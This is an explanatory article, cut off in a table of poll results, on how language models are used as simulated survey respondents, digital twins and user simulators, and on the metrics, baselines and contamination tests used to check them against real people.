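# Simulated users built from language models as evaluators of products and policies

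## What are simulated users, and how are they built?

A simulated user is a language model set up to answer questions or act like a person, such as a survey respondent, a shopper, a voter or a customer typing to a chatbot. Companies, polling firms, campaigns and researchers put questions to simulated users and treat the answers as evidence about what real people think or would do. A group of simulated respondents that represents a population is called a simulated sample, though research papers often call it a "silicon sample" or "synthetic sample". The idea developed around 2023. By the summer of 2026, investors valued one company that sells these simulations at $2 billion.

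Suppose a drinks company can afford to launch only one of two bottled teas. Concept A is an unsweetened green tea, and concept B is a black tea with lemon and some sugar. Companies usually choose by paying a research firm to recruit, say, 1,000 adults, show each of them both concepts and ask which they would rather buy. Those 1,000 people are the sample. If 54 percent of them pick A, that overall figure is the topline. The company can also look at just part of the sample. If 180 respondents are under 30 and 45 percent of those pick A, the 45 percent is a subgroup estimate. It may matter more than the topline if the company hopes to sell to students.

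Both numbers depend partly on chance, because a different 1,000 people would have answered a little differently. Survey researchers call this sampling error. At 95 percent confidence, it is about 3 percentage points in either direction for a random sample of 1,000 and about 7 for a group of 180. So the company can be fairly sure that A leads among adults in general, but it cannot tell which tea leads among the under-30s. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it is expensive because the research firm has to recruit four times as many people.

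Some questions need an experiment, such as whether a tax office's reminder letter would work better with an extra line about how many neighbors have already paid. The office could assign people at random to read one version or the other, then ask whether they would pay within the week. If 62 percent of those who saw the extra line say yes, against 57 percent of the rest, the treatment effect is 5 points. With 500 people in each group, the sampling error on that difference is about 6 points, so the office could not tell the effect from zero even with this fairly large experiment.

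A simulation replaces the people in a survey with a language model and keeps the rest of the procedure. The drinks company writes or buys 1,000 short descriptions of people, sends each one to the model together with the two concepts, and has 1,000 answers within minutes. The spreadsheet looks much like a survey's, with a topline and a row for the under-30s, but no person has considered the tea. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, call such results predictions and keep the word "measurement" for surveys of people. The distinction is sound, although they wrote for Verasight, which sells surveys of people and so has a stake in it.

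A margin of error calculated from the number of simulated respondents is close to meaningless. A company can increase its simulated sample from 1,000 to 100,000 at little cost, which nearly eliminates sampling error but doesn't correct what the model gets wrong about the people it simulates, such as tea drinkers. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000, their average topline error fell only from 6.8 percentage points to 6.7.

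### From census records to a percentage

Morris and colleagues published the full method, including the prompts, for THESEUS, a system they intended as the strongest version of the approach they could build. The method starts with choosing a population, in their case adult US citizens. The next step is to create personas, the descriptions of people that the model receives before it answers. The quick way to do this is to have the model invent them. In Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, ranks this as the weakest option because language models reproduce average behavior well and outliers badly.

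THESEUS instead draws 1,000 records from the 2023 American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey. Each persona takes its age, sex, race, education, income and home area from one real respondent. Drawing each trait separately would sometimes produce unrealistic combinations, such as a retired 19-year-old. The team then added facts about the home area, such as its median income and how it voted in 2020.

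Census records contain no opinions, though, and a person's existing opinions are the best predictors of their answers to political questions. Morris and colleagues used about 15,000 interviews with real Verasight panelists to fit statistical models that predict party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits from demographics. They then used those models to assign each persona a set of attitudes. The one persona they print in full is a Black man between 45 and 64 in South Carolina, with at most a high-school diploma and a household income under $25,000, all taken from a census record. He is also described as an independent who is "very liberal", is worse off than a year ago and did not vote in 2024, but these details are statistical guesses. The team estimates that such guesses account for about 3.6 points of error, more than half of the system's total. This "synthetic" poll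 therefore relies on a lot of ordinary polling, and the interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000 to collect.

Then comes the prompt, which combines the persona, the question and an instruction about the form of the answer. For the tea company it might read like this (the example is invented):

> You are simulating one adult with this profile. Age: 27. Sex: female. Home: Columbus, Ohio. Education: college degree. Household income: $48,000. Buys bottled drinks about twice a week.
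>
> A company is considering two bottled teas at the same price. A is an unsweetened green tea. B is a black tea with lemon, lightly sweetened. How likely is this person to prefer each one? Give two probabilities that add up to 1.

A plausible output is "A: 0.46, B: 0.54".

The person who writes the prompt can partly determine the answers. In their first study, Morris and colleagues got almost no "don't know" responses from simulated users to a question about housing rules, though many real people had no view on it. The THESEUS prompt addresses this by giving the model target ranges of 2 to 5 percent "don't know" on presidential approval and 18 to 35 percent on obscure policy questions. This is a sensible fix, but it means the share of undecided people in the results comes largely from the researchers' expectations.

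Seemingly cosmetic choices, such as how a profile is formatted, also affect a simulated user's answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested two Claude models on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Rewriting the same profile from a bulleted list into a sentence changed about 9 percent of the predicted answers, while running the identical prompt a second time changed only 1 to 3 percent.

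There are several ways to get an answer from the model. The most lifelike is to have it pick one option, as a respondent would. Asking for a probability on every option, as in the tea example, keeps more information, and Chen and colleagues found that it brought the distribution of answers much closer to the human one. On their American questions, the distance between the two distributions was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with stated probabilities, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum. Stating probabilities is harder for the model, however, and the smallest one they tried, with 8 billion parameters, returned unusable output 85 percent of the time on an international values survey.

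Instead of using the numbers a model states, a researcher can read the probabilities it computes internally before it answers. This seems to work worse, though it sounds more rigorous. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes experiments by the Stanford researcher Nicole Meister and colleagues in which those internal probabilities did not look much like human distributions. Asking the model to state the distribution or to simulate the answers of 30 people worked better.

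In product research, the model can also answer in free text. It writes a sentence or two about whether the persona would buy the tea, and a separate program converts the text into a rating, for instance by checking which of five reference statements it most resembles. The consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive tested a method of this kind against 57 consumer surveys on personal-care products. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reviews the study.

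What remains is arithmetic. Suppose 30 percent of the tea company's personas came out under 30, when the true share among adults is 20 percent. Each young persona gets a weight of 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, and each older one a weight of 0.80/0.70, or 1.14. The estimate for concept A is the weighted average

Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of persona i and pᵢ the probability that it prefers A. If the young personas average 0.44 and the older ones 0.58, the topline is 55.2 percent; without the weights it would be 53.8. Real projects weight on many traits at once, usually by "raking", which means adjusting the weights for one trait after another until all the totals match the census.

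Morris and colleagues also tried an optional last step. They asked the model to research each topic and estimate what percentage of the whole country would give each answer, then adjusted the simulated respondents' probabilities so that the overall result fell halfway between the original result and that estimate. The adjustment helped, especially on hard questions about recent events. Strictly speaking, though, the output is then a blend of a simulated poll and the model's guess at what a poll would find.

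### Personas, twins, trained models and conversation partners

The pipeline above produces demographic personas, the cheapest and most common kind of simulated user. They require only an off-the-shelf model and a few traits per person. According to Chen and colleagues, product teams use them to decide which features to build first, marketers use them to test messages and estimate demand in different segments, and policy analysts use them to gauge how a population might react to a measure. Because each persona is defined only by its listed traits, the method can't capture differences between people who share them, such as two 27-year-old graduates in Columbus who may agree about very little.

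A digital twin avoids this by imitating one real, identifiable person. Its builders need extensive data about that person, such as a long interview or answers to hundreds of survey questions. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe how the polling firm Gallup does this. Starting in fall 2025, about 1,000 members of its panel sat for in-depth interviews. The model uses a member's answers from the interview and earlier surveys to predict how that member would respond to a new question. Gallup calls a collection of such agents on one topic an "agent bank".

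Because each twin is modeled on a real person, researchers can ask both the same question and compare their answers, which they can't do with an invented persona. Gupta reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026) that one such comparison found twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they are modeled on. Twins also raise privacy problems that personas mostly avoid. Sales material uses the term more loosely, and even Morris and colleagues apply it to agents they built from census data, whose opinions are not those of any particular person.

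Fine-tuning changes the model itself, by training it further on records of human answers, whereas the previous two approaches change only what the model reads. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, demonstrates this with a national dietary survey in which people list everything they ate the day before. Each training example combines a question, a respondent's demographics, and that respondent's answer. After training on the survey's first wave, the model generates answers for participants in the second wave from their demographics alone. Sarstedt, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, cite Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned for behavioral research, which predicts human responses better than the original Llama model.

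Fine-tuning suits a survey that an organization repeats every year or two, since the earlier waves supply the training data. It works poorly for a new subject, such as last month's news, because researchers must first survey people about it, as Morris and colleagues point out.

A user simulator, by contrast, plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant, so that developers can test the assistant without recruiting anyone. It needs a goal, some facts that the user knows and usually a persona. If the tea company installs a chatbot for complaints, a tester might tell the simulator that it is a customer whose delivery arrived broken, that it wants a refund and will refuse a voucher, and that it should give the order number only when the chatbot asks. At every turn the simulator receives the conversation so far and writes the customer's next message, until the customer gets the refund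 or gives up. A person or another model then grades the transcript.

A survey persona can give a bad answer without affecting the next persona, but a simulated user's error in a conversation affects the turns that follow. For example, if a simulated customer volunteers the order number in its opening message, the chatbot never has to ask for it, so the test doesn't check whether the chatbot would have asked.

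### Homo silicus

Much of this goes back to a proposal by the MIT economist John Horton. Economists have long deduced how *Homo economicus*, an idealized person, would behave given certain money, information and preferences. Horton suggested giving the same things to a language model, which he called *Homo silicus*, and running the scenario instead of working out the behavior mathematically. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) presents the current version of the argument. The first draft used GPT-3, and a revision in February 2026 uses dozens of newer models.

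Horton and colleagues give two reasons why a language model might reflect how people behave. Its training data contain an enormous amount of ordinary writing in which people shop, haggle, complain about prices and weigh up job offers. They also contain most of published social science. This second source also creates a problem, because a model trained on reports of a famous experiment may simply reproduce the published result, which looks just like a successful simulation.

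Horton and colleagues' best-known example comes from a 1986 study in which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues told people about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm. About 82 percent called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same story with four new prices, from $16 to $100, and six political personas, from socialist to libertarian. They collected 100 answers for each combination, 2,400 in all. Answers from left-wing personas were more critical of the increases than those from conservative and libertarian ones, and bigger increases generally drew more disapproval.

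All of this is believable, but no human data supports the part about politics, because the original study reported little about its respondents. The answers were also strangely uniform. In about half of the combinations, all 100 were the same, and 100 real conservatives would probably not agree so completely.

Horton and his two coauthors claim less for the method than its sellers do. They compare a simulation to an economist's toy model, recommend it mainly for piloting studies cheaply, and write that the results still need to be confirmed with real people. All three have a financial stake in Expected Parrot, which makes software for such simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic.

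In the same year as Horton's work, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of American survey respondents and compared its answers with the respondents' own. Chen and colleagues credit this work with launching the "silicon sample".

### The appeal

The first reasons to use simulated users are money and time. Gligorić puts a typical survey at $20,000 and four weeks. Horton and colleagues ran their experiments in minutes for what they call a trivial amount of money. Human surveys are also getting harder to do. Morris and colleagues estimate that only 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans now complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, Horton describes similar problems in market research, including collapsing response rates, slow answers and declining quality.

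Simulated respondents are fast enough to change what researchers try. A survey designer choosing between "How often do you eat fruit?" and "Yesterday, did you eat any fruit?" can test both on them in an afternoon, and Gligorić recommends this kind of pretesting. If the simulated answers are misleading, the draft questionnaire will be slightly worse, but it will still go to real respondents.

Simulated users are also attractive for studying rare groups. A national sample of 1,000 contains very few dairy farmers or recent widowers, and recruiting more is slow, whereas a model can simulate a thousand dairy farmers as easily as ten. Marlar and Ritter list hard-to-reach populations among the possible uses that Gallup is considering. But because these groups are hard to survey, there is also the least human data to check the simulation against, so there is less reason to trust its results for them.

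A related argument is that people hide things from studies. Ned Koh, a co-founder of the simulation company Aaru, told Fortune (2026) that some patients do not even tell their families which medicines they take and will certainly not tell researchers. He may well be right, but a model would have to learn what those patients take from some other source. Koh also has a commercial interest in the argument, because his company sells simulations as an alternative to such studies.

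Finally, some tests are risky to run on real customers. MIT Sloan cites Anthropic, which tested a pricing change for its Claude Code programming tool and had to back down when the test went viral and developers revolted. A CVS Health executive says on the website of Simile, the new simulation company with the highest valuation, that teams can now "fail safely in a controlled environment". Simile's manifesto, *The Simulation Company*, compares this to pilots, who do not train with real passengers. Pilots came to train in flight simulators because engineers could check the simulators against aircraft, and a simulated public needs to be checked against real people in the same way.

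### Who builds and buys them in 2026

Simile grew out of the Stanford research on digital twins. In February 2026 it raised $100 million in a round led by Index Ventures, with investors including the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026). In July it raised another $200 million at a $2 billion valuation. Its clients include CVS Health, Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront, according to Dina's *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026), which notes that the 85 to 99 percent accuracy Simile advertises is the company's own figure. CVS used 400,000 twins to study why millions of patients never fill their prescriptions or fail to finish them, according to PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service*.

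Aaru is the other prominent startup. Fortune lists EY, Accenture, McDonald's, Bayer and the film company A24 among its clients and investors, and reports that the sparkling-water company Spindrift worked with Aaru before launching a still tea. In December 2025 Aaru raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion, though some investors paid a lower price. Its annual revenue was less than $10 million. Its best-known success, repeated in Research Live's *Accenture invests in synthetic audience startup Aaru*, is a forecast that came within 371 votes of the result in a New York Democratic primary. One accurate forecast is weak evidence without a list of all the forecasts Aaru made.

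Some consulting firms have a financial interest in recommending simulated users to their clients. Accenture has invested in Aaru and plans to use its simulations in client work. EY advertises "synthetic populations" on which a business can test a strategy before committing to it.

The established polling companies have been more cautious, and they have an older business to protect. Gallup works with Simile and is doing its own checks of the method. Marlar and Ritter promise that simulated responses will not go into Gallup's published population estimates. YouGov sells Parallax, which builds a twin of each of many real panel members and lets a client put the same questions to actual people in as little as 30 minutes. The company says Parallax cannot replace its tracking studies, which measure changes in opinion over time and bring in most of its revenue. Ipsos has partnered with a Stanford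 laboratory to build and test panels of twins.

Political campaigns are also interested. Novelli and his colleagues have drawn up guidelines for parties that want to use simulated focus groups. In Karpas's interview, Novelli accepts such groups for internal brainstorming but not for a decision such as whether to enter an alliance. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, published in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, Greenwood (2026) grants that simulated respondents may produce some useful predictions but insists that they differ fundamentally from human beings.

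## How is a simulation's agreement with real people measured?

The right measure depends on the decision. The drinks company choosing between two teas mostly needs to know what share of adults prefer tea A. A retailer that sends each customer a different offer needs an accurate prediction for each one. The tax office needs to know which of its draft letters works best, and by how much.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, distinguish three kinds of agreement. Simulated answers have "predictive validity" if they match those of the individuals being simulated, "distributional validity" if the answers as a whole have the right average, spread and shape, and "substantive validity" if they preserve relationships, such as younger people being keener on a product. A sample can do well on one and badly on another, so they advise against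 adding the three into a single score.

The table lists the usual measures. In it, h is a person's real answer and s is the simulated answer for the same person.

| Measure | Formula | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Topline error | absolute gap between simulated and real percentage, averaged over options and questions | polls, choosing between products |
| Individual accuracy | 1 − (mean absolute deviation of s from h) / (range of the scale) | predicting or filling in one person's answer |
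| Correlation across people | correlation of s with h over everyone who answered one question | telling customers apart |
| Correlation across questions | correlation of s with h over many questions | ranking products or policies |
| Ratio of standard deviations | SD of s / SD of h | market segments, polarization |
| Normalized accuracy | simulation's accuracy / people's accuracy in repeating their own answers | judging digital twins |
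| Correlation of treatment effects | correlation of simulated with real effects over many experiments | picking the best message |
| Size of treatment effects | simulated effect / real effect | deciding whether a message is worth its cost |

### Good scores from bad simulations

A simulation can get the topline exactly right and still be very wrong about groups. Suppose under-30s are a fifth of the tea company's market and 45 percent of them prefer tea A, but the simulation estimates 57 percent. If its estimate for everyone else is 3 points too low, the errors cancel (0.2 × 12 = 0.8 × 3). The topline is then correct, but the simulation could lead the company to sell tea A to under-30s, most of whom don't prefer it.

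Individual accuracy is even easier to misread, because a program can score well without using any information about the individuals. Suppose people rate their interest in a tea from 0 to 1, and the real ratings are spread evenly across the scale. A program that answers 0.5 for everyone is off by 0.25 on average. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so the program scores 75 percent. Random answers would score 67 percent, and answering 0 every time would score 50 percent. If the real ratings were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, answering 0.5 every time would score 95 percent.

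Correlation avoids this particular trap. For n pairs of answers it is

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²]

where the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 to 1, but its meaning depends on what i counts. If i counts people answering one question, a high r means that the simulation can tell an enthusiast from a skeptic. If i counts questions, r can be high without any such ability. Imagine that lemonade, green tea and celery soda get average ratings of 80, 50 and 20 out of 100, and one customer rates them 85, 45 and 30. A program that gives everyone the averages has a correlation of 0.97 with this customer, simply because most people like lemonade better than celery soda. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, correlate across people, and they note that an earlier twin study got a higher figure by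 correlating across questions. Anyone comparing the two numbers would be comparing different things.

Correlation is also unaffected by errors that shift all the answers by the same amount or stretch them by the same factor. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues gave four models the profiles of more than 10,000 Europeans and compared the simulated attitudes toward AI with the real ones. For general attitudes, Grok's averages for different education groups had a correlation of 0.98 with the real averages, but the differences between the groups were more than three times as large as the real ones.

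The ratio of standard deviations detects some of this. A ratio below 1 means that simulated people differ too little, and a ratio above 1 means that they differ too much. But the ratio can't show whether the right people hold the right views. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) points out that shuffling all the simulated answers to a question among the respondents leaves the average and the spread unchanged. A low ratio also isn't always a failure. In the European data, an ordinary statistical model trained on real answers had a ratio of only 0.48, yet it predicted individuals better than any language model did. The best guess about a person is roughly the average of similar people, and such averages vary less than people do. These guesses are fine for predicting one customer's rating, but they are useless for counting how many customers are enthusiastic.

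Agreement with individuals and agreement with the overall distribution of answers can move in opposite directions. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 Americans answered two questions about vaccines. On one question, more formal prompts improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals but moved its overall distribution further from the real one. The study measured individual agreement with a weighted kappa, which can rise just because the predictions are more spread out. In 8 of the 23 comparisons where kappa rose, the squared errors rose too.

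When a simulation is compared with experiments, the main danger is assuming that it predicts the size of effects correctly because it ranks them correctly. Suppose three letters from a tax office raise payment by 1, 2 and 5 points, and a simulation predicts 3, 6 and 15. The correlation is perfect, and the office can use the predictions to pick the best letter. But if a letter must raise payment by more than 10 points to cover its cost, the office will send the third letter and lose money. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, found strong correlations between predicted and actual results across 469 effects from 70 American survey experiments, but the predictions systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

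### Baselines and ceilings

A baseline is the score that a method with less information would get. The lowest one worth reporting is the score for random answers. In Peng and colleagues' studies, random answers scored 62.9 percent for individual accuracy, while the digital twins scored 74.8 percent. A more useful baseline gives the same model only a few demographic facts, to show whether the interviews and long questionnaires behind a digital twin were worth collecting. Huang and Lee used a conventional statistical model with the same six demographic variables that the language models received. Under their standard prompt, the language models agreed with individuals less well than the statistical model did in four of six comparisons. However, the statistical model had the advantage of being trained on other respondents' real answers to the same questions.

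The hardest baseline to beat may be predicting the average human answer to each question for every person. Ahn and colleagues found that this baseline scored higher than the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. Of the 52 studies they reviewed that used simulated answers, only six compared predictions with each participant's answers over multiple questions, and none of those six reported this baseline.

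The ceiling comes from people's own inconsistency. If someone answers "agree" in March and "strongly agree" in April, no simulation can be right both times. Researchers therefore ask the same people again, often a few weeks later, and divide the simulation's accuracy by this retest consistency. On an earlier set of questions, people in Peng and colleagues' panel reproduced their own answers with 81.7 percent accuracy. A simulation with 72 percent would then score 88 percent after the division, which sounds close to perfect. But random answers at 62.9 percent would score 77. Dividing by the ceiling without subtracting a baseline makes everything look good. A fairer version is

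(accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

which gives 0 to a simulation that only matches the baseline and 1 to one that matches the retest.

Ahn and colleagues address the same problem by first subtracting the average answer to each question, which leaves how each person differs from other people. In a dataset where about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, 61 percent of the variance in these differences was stable over roughly four weeks, so a simulation could explain at most 61 percent. The digital twins explained 5.3 percent, or about 9 percent of that maximum. The twins' builders had reported 88 percent, which they calculated by dividing plain accuracy by retest consistency.

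### Bias and sampling error

A simulated percentage can be wrong because the sample is small or because the model is wrong about people. The two errors add up:

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

Here n is the number of respondents, variance measures how much individual answers differ, and bias is the error that would remain with infinitely many respondents. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public 50/50, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An ideal random poll of 100 people has no bias, so its mean squared error is 0.25/100 = 0.0025. The square root is 0.05, so the poll's typical error is 5 percentage points.

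A simulation with a 5-point bias might put the figure at 55 percent when the truth is 50. Its squared bias is 0.05² = 0.0025, so its typical error is about the same as that of the poll of 100. With 10,000 simulated respondents, sampling adds almost nothing to that error, which comes to 5.02 points. But the 95 percent interval runs from 54 to 56 percent, which excludes the true figure. With 100 simulated respondents, the interval would run from about 45 to 65 percent and include it. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, propose a way to limit the number of simulated respondents so that the interval stays reliable.

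Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, turn the same comparison into a unit. A simulation is worth r respondents, where

r = V / G

The number of respondents a simulation is worth, r, is V divided by G, where V is the average variance of a single person's answer and G is the simulation's mean squared error. In the example, r is 0.25/0.0025, or 100. Across 961 questions from seven survey programs, sixteen models were worth only 6 to 23 respondents each. Guessing that the public splits evenly among the options was worth 4, and copying another population's answer to the same question was worth 10, more than any of the five open models.

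The error on a single question can be much larger than these averages. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Comparing its answers with a second model's doesn't reliably reveal such failures, because when the best model missed by more than 5 points, the runner-up erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

The human survey used for checking also has sampling error, which makes a good simulation look worse than it is when the sample is small. Even a perfect simulation of the tea company's under-30s would differ by about 3 points, on average, from the result for the 180 real ones in its survey. Bang and colleagues subtract this expected difference where they know the sample sizes.

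### Contamination

A model that saw a survey's results in training can score well by recalling them. Bang and colleagues found a likely case, in which Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the widely cited General Social Survey but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programs. Psychological questionnaires have the same problem, and *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports stronger signs of contamination for two heavily cited ones than for two less cited ones.

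Asking a model to recall survey results is a weak test of whether its estimates rely on memorized data. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes 180 requests for published survey figures, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, and the models declined every time. Yet on one set of questions their estimates had error scores of 2.1 to 2.9, compared with 9.4 for the best constant guess. The models may have estimated public opinion well or partly remembered the results, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

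A better test uses results that the model cannot have seen. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested a model on experiments that had not been published or posted by its training cutoff, and its predictions still correlated highly with the results. Researchers can also compare versions of a model trained before and after a survey came out, as in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. If memory explains the accuracy, the later version should do better, though it may also do better because it is a better model.

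The cleanest test is to have models predict the results of polls conducted after their training. Bang and colleagues collected 250 questions from polls conducted between October 1 and November 6, 2026, after all their models had finished training, and gave the models no web search. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents, more than on the older surveys, mainly because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where simulations do better. Memorized results therefore don't explain the models' performance in general. But new polls often repeat old questions. For 44 repeated questions, reusing the previous result, typically 12 days old, was worth 286 respondents, compared with 18 to 86 for the models. Simulations should therefore have to predict new results better than the previous poll does, for example by beating last month's approval rating when they forecast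 presidential approval.

### Checks that need little human data

Some failures show up before anyone pays for a survey. If simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 and simulated women at 4, the average person, in a population of men and women, cannot be at 5. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, build two tests on this. They write the average as

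average = q × men + (1 − q) × women

The weak test requires q to lie between 0 and 1 for most claims. The strong test requires the same q to work for all the claims on a topic, as it would if the model's answers all reflected a single population.

The study covered six models, four divisive topics and four ways of asking for the average opinion, which made 96 combinations. Only 12 met the weak test at a standard of 80 percent of claims, and 19 passed the strong one. The weak test is harsh where simulated men and women barely differ, because a little noise then pushes the average outside the range. Still, such results give a company good reason to hesitate before using the model's "average customer".

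Neumann and colleagues also checked whether groups differ where people would expect them to. Men and women should agree that "A circle is round" is harmless and disagree somewhat about claims on abortion. None of nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini, got both right. Fine-tuning one of them on human ratings corrected the gaps between groups but lowered its pass rate on the weak test from 44 to 19 percent. A simulation could pass all of these checks and still be inaccurate, because a model can be consistently wrong.

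### Does a questionnaire measure the same thing in a model?

Psychologists often measure a trait with a scale, a set of questions whose answers they add up. The total is meaningful only if the questions relate to each other as intended. In a scale for work engagement, for example, questions about energy should form one cluster and questions about dedication another. If a model's answers cluster differently from people's, its total means something else, even when the averages match. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports that typical scores did not differ significantly between real and simulated respondents, but that the test for a shared structure failed.

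In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) ran a much larger audit. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees from a survey of 263 and had the models answer the survey's 68 questions as those employees. A combined score from 0 to 1 covered the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions, the scales' internal consistency, group differences and one chain of effects, in which attitudes toward change influence engagement, which in turn influences job performance. The 100 employees' real answers scored 0.89 and the best model scored 0.81. A statistical generator with no language model, fitted to the other 163 employees, scored 0.82.

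The simulated employees were too coherent. Parts of a questionnaire that should measure different things were hard to tell apart in 67 percent of pairs, compared with 33 percent among the real employees. On the engagement scale, the models' question clusters had an average similarity of 0.86 to the human ones, against a chance baseline of 0.76 from randomly relabeling the questions. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance.

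Such differences make later analysis unreliable. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a formula for job performance to each model's simulated employees and applied it to real ones. For 20 of the 37 models, the formula did worse than predicting average performance for everyone. They still consider simulations adequate for a pilot study that needs only the direction of an effect, since 36 models got the direction of the main chain right. But they also tested seven chains that had no significant effect in the human data, and the median model produced a significant effect for two of them.

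## Do simulated samples reproduce opinion polls?

Simulated samples come close to real polls on a few questions, mainly presidential approval and which party people plan to vote for. On most other questions, they differ from a real poll by more than a second real poll would, and their results are usually less accurate for subgroups than for the full sample.

Simulated results already appear in the news. According to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, Axios used findings from Aaru to report in March 2026 that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) includes synthetic surveys among the reasons.

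### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, and had it predict whom each person had voted for between 2012 and 2020. The predictions matched the respondents' actual choices about 90 percent of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* But the task was easy, because the descriptions included party identification and most Americans who identify with a party vote for it. Guessing that each person voted for their own party would also have scored well.

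A year later, Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, ran a similar test with ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. The simulated averages were close to those in the ANES, but the answers varied less than real ones, and the relationships between answers and personal traits were often wrong. For example, the simulated data could differ significantly from the real survey in how much warmer people felt toward a party with each extra decade of age.

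Small changes in the wording of the prompt also changed the distribution of answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. Polls are often useful because they show change over time, but a pollster who saw support fall by 4 points in such a simulation couldn't tell whether public opinion or the software had changed.

### Verasight's tests

The most detailed public evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from Verasight, which sells human surveys and so benefits if simulations look bad. But it has published its prompts and the simulation's errors on each question, and its reports include the cases where the simulation did well.

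In its first test of simulated respondents, in 2025, a polling firm turned 1,500 members of its panel into personas and compared their simulated answers with their real ones. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the main results. Across several models, the simulations missed Trump's approval rating and the "generic ballot", the question of which party's candidate people would support for Congress, by 4 to 23 points. With the best model, the average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and the error for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump reached 15. Morris and colleagues recall that on a new question about housing rules, the simulation put the wrong side in the lead. The simulation also recorded about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him.

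Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, tested questions on topics beyond politics. They invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, put them to 2,000 American adults, and had GPT-5.2 answer as each of those adults. The personas listed demographics, ideology, party and 2024 vote. On the 52 questions that allowed a single answer, the simulated percentages differed from the survey results by an average of 14.5 points.

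That is worse than it sounds because, with about six options per question, the average option attracted only 17 percent of people. On an average question, more than 40 percent of the simulated respondents would have had to change their answers to match the human result.

The errors varied widely by subject, averaging 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The simulation came within 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, and within 3.4 on whether capitalism works for the average American. It missed by 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones, and by 30 on people's experiences of inadequate medical care. Morris and Leff's explanation is that a persona's party and demographics are good predictors of its view of protests but very poor predictors of its experiences with doctors.

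Simulated answers to "select all that apply" questions were so inaccurate that Morris and Leff left them out of these averages. One question asked which animals, from a house cat to a velociraptor, people could beat in an unarmed fight. People tick several boxes on such questions, but GPT-5.2 very often ticked only one or two. It never chose 24 of the 77 options across all these questions, including one that 40 percent of people had picked. A company that asked simulated customers which of ten features they use would run into the same problem.

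### Sixteen political questions

In June 2026 Morris and colleagues published results for THESEUS, their system built from census records, on 16 political questions. It used GPT-5.4 and, unlike the earlier tests, asked for a probability for every option. The table gives its average miss per option on each question. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the smallest share of simulated respondents who would have to change their answer for the results to match the human ones. This share allows a fairer comparison between questions, because the average miss tends to be smaller when a question has more options.

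| Question | Options | Average miss (points) | Share who would have to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
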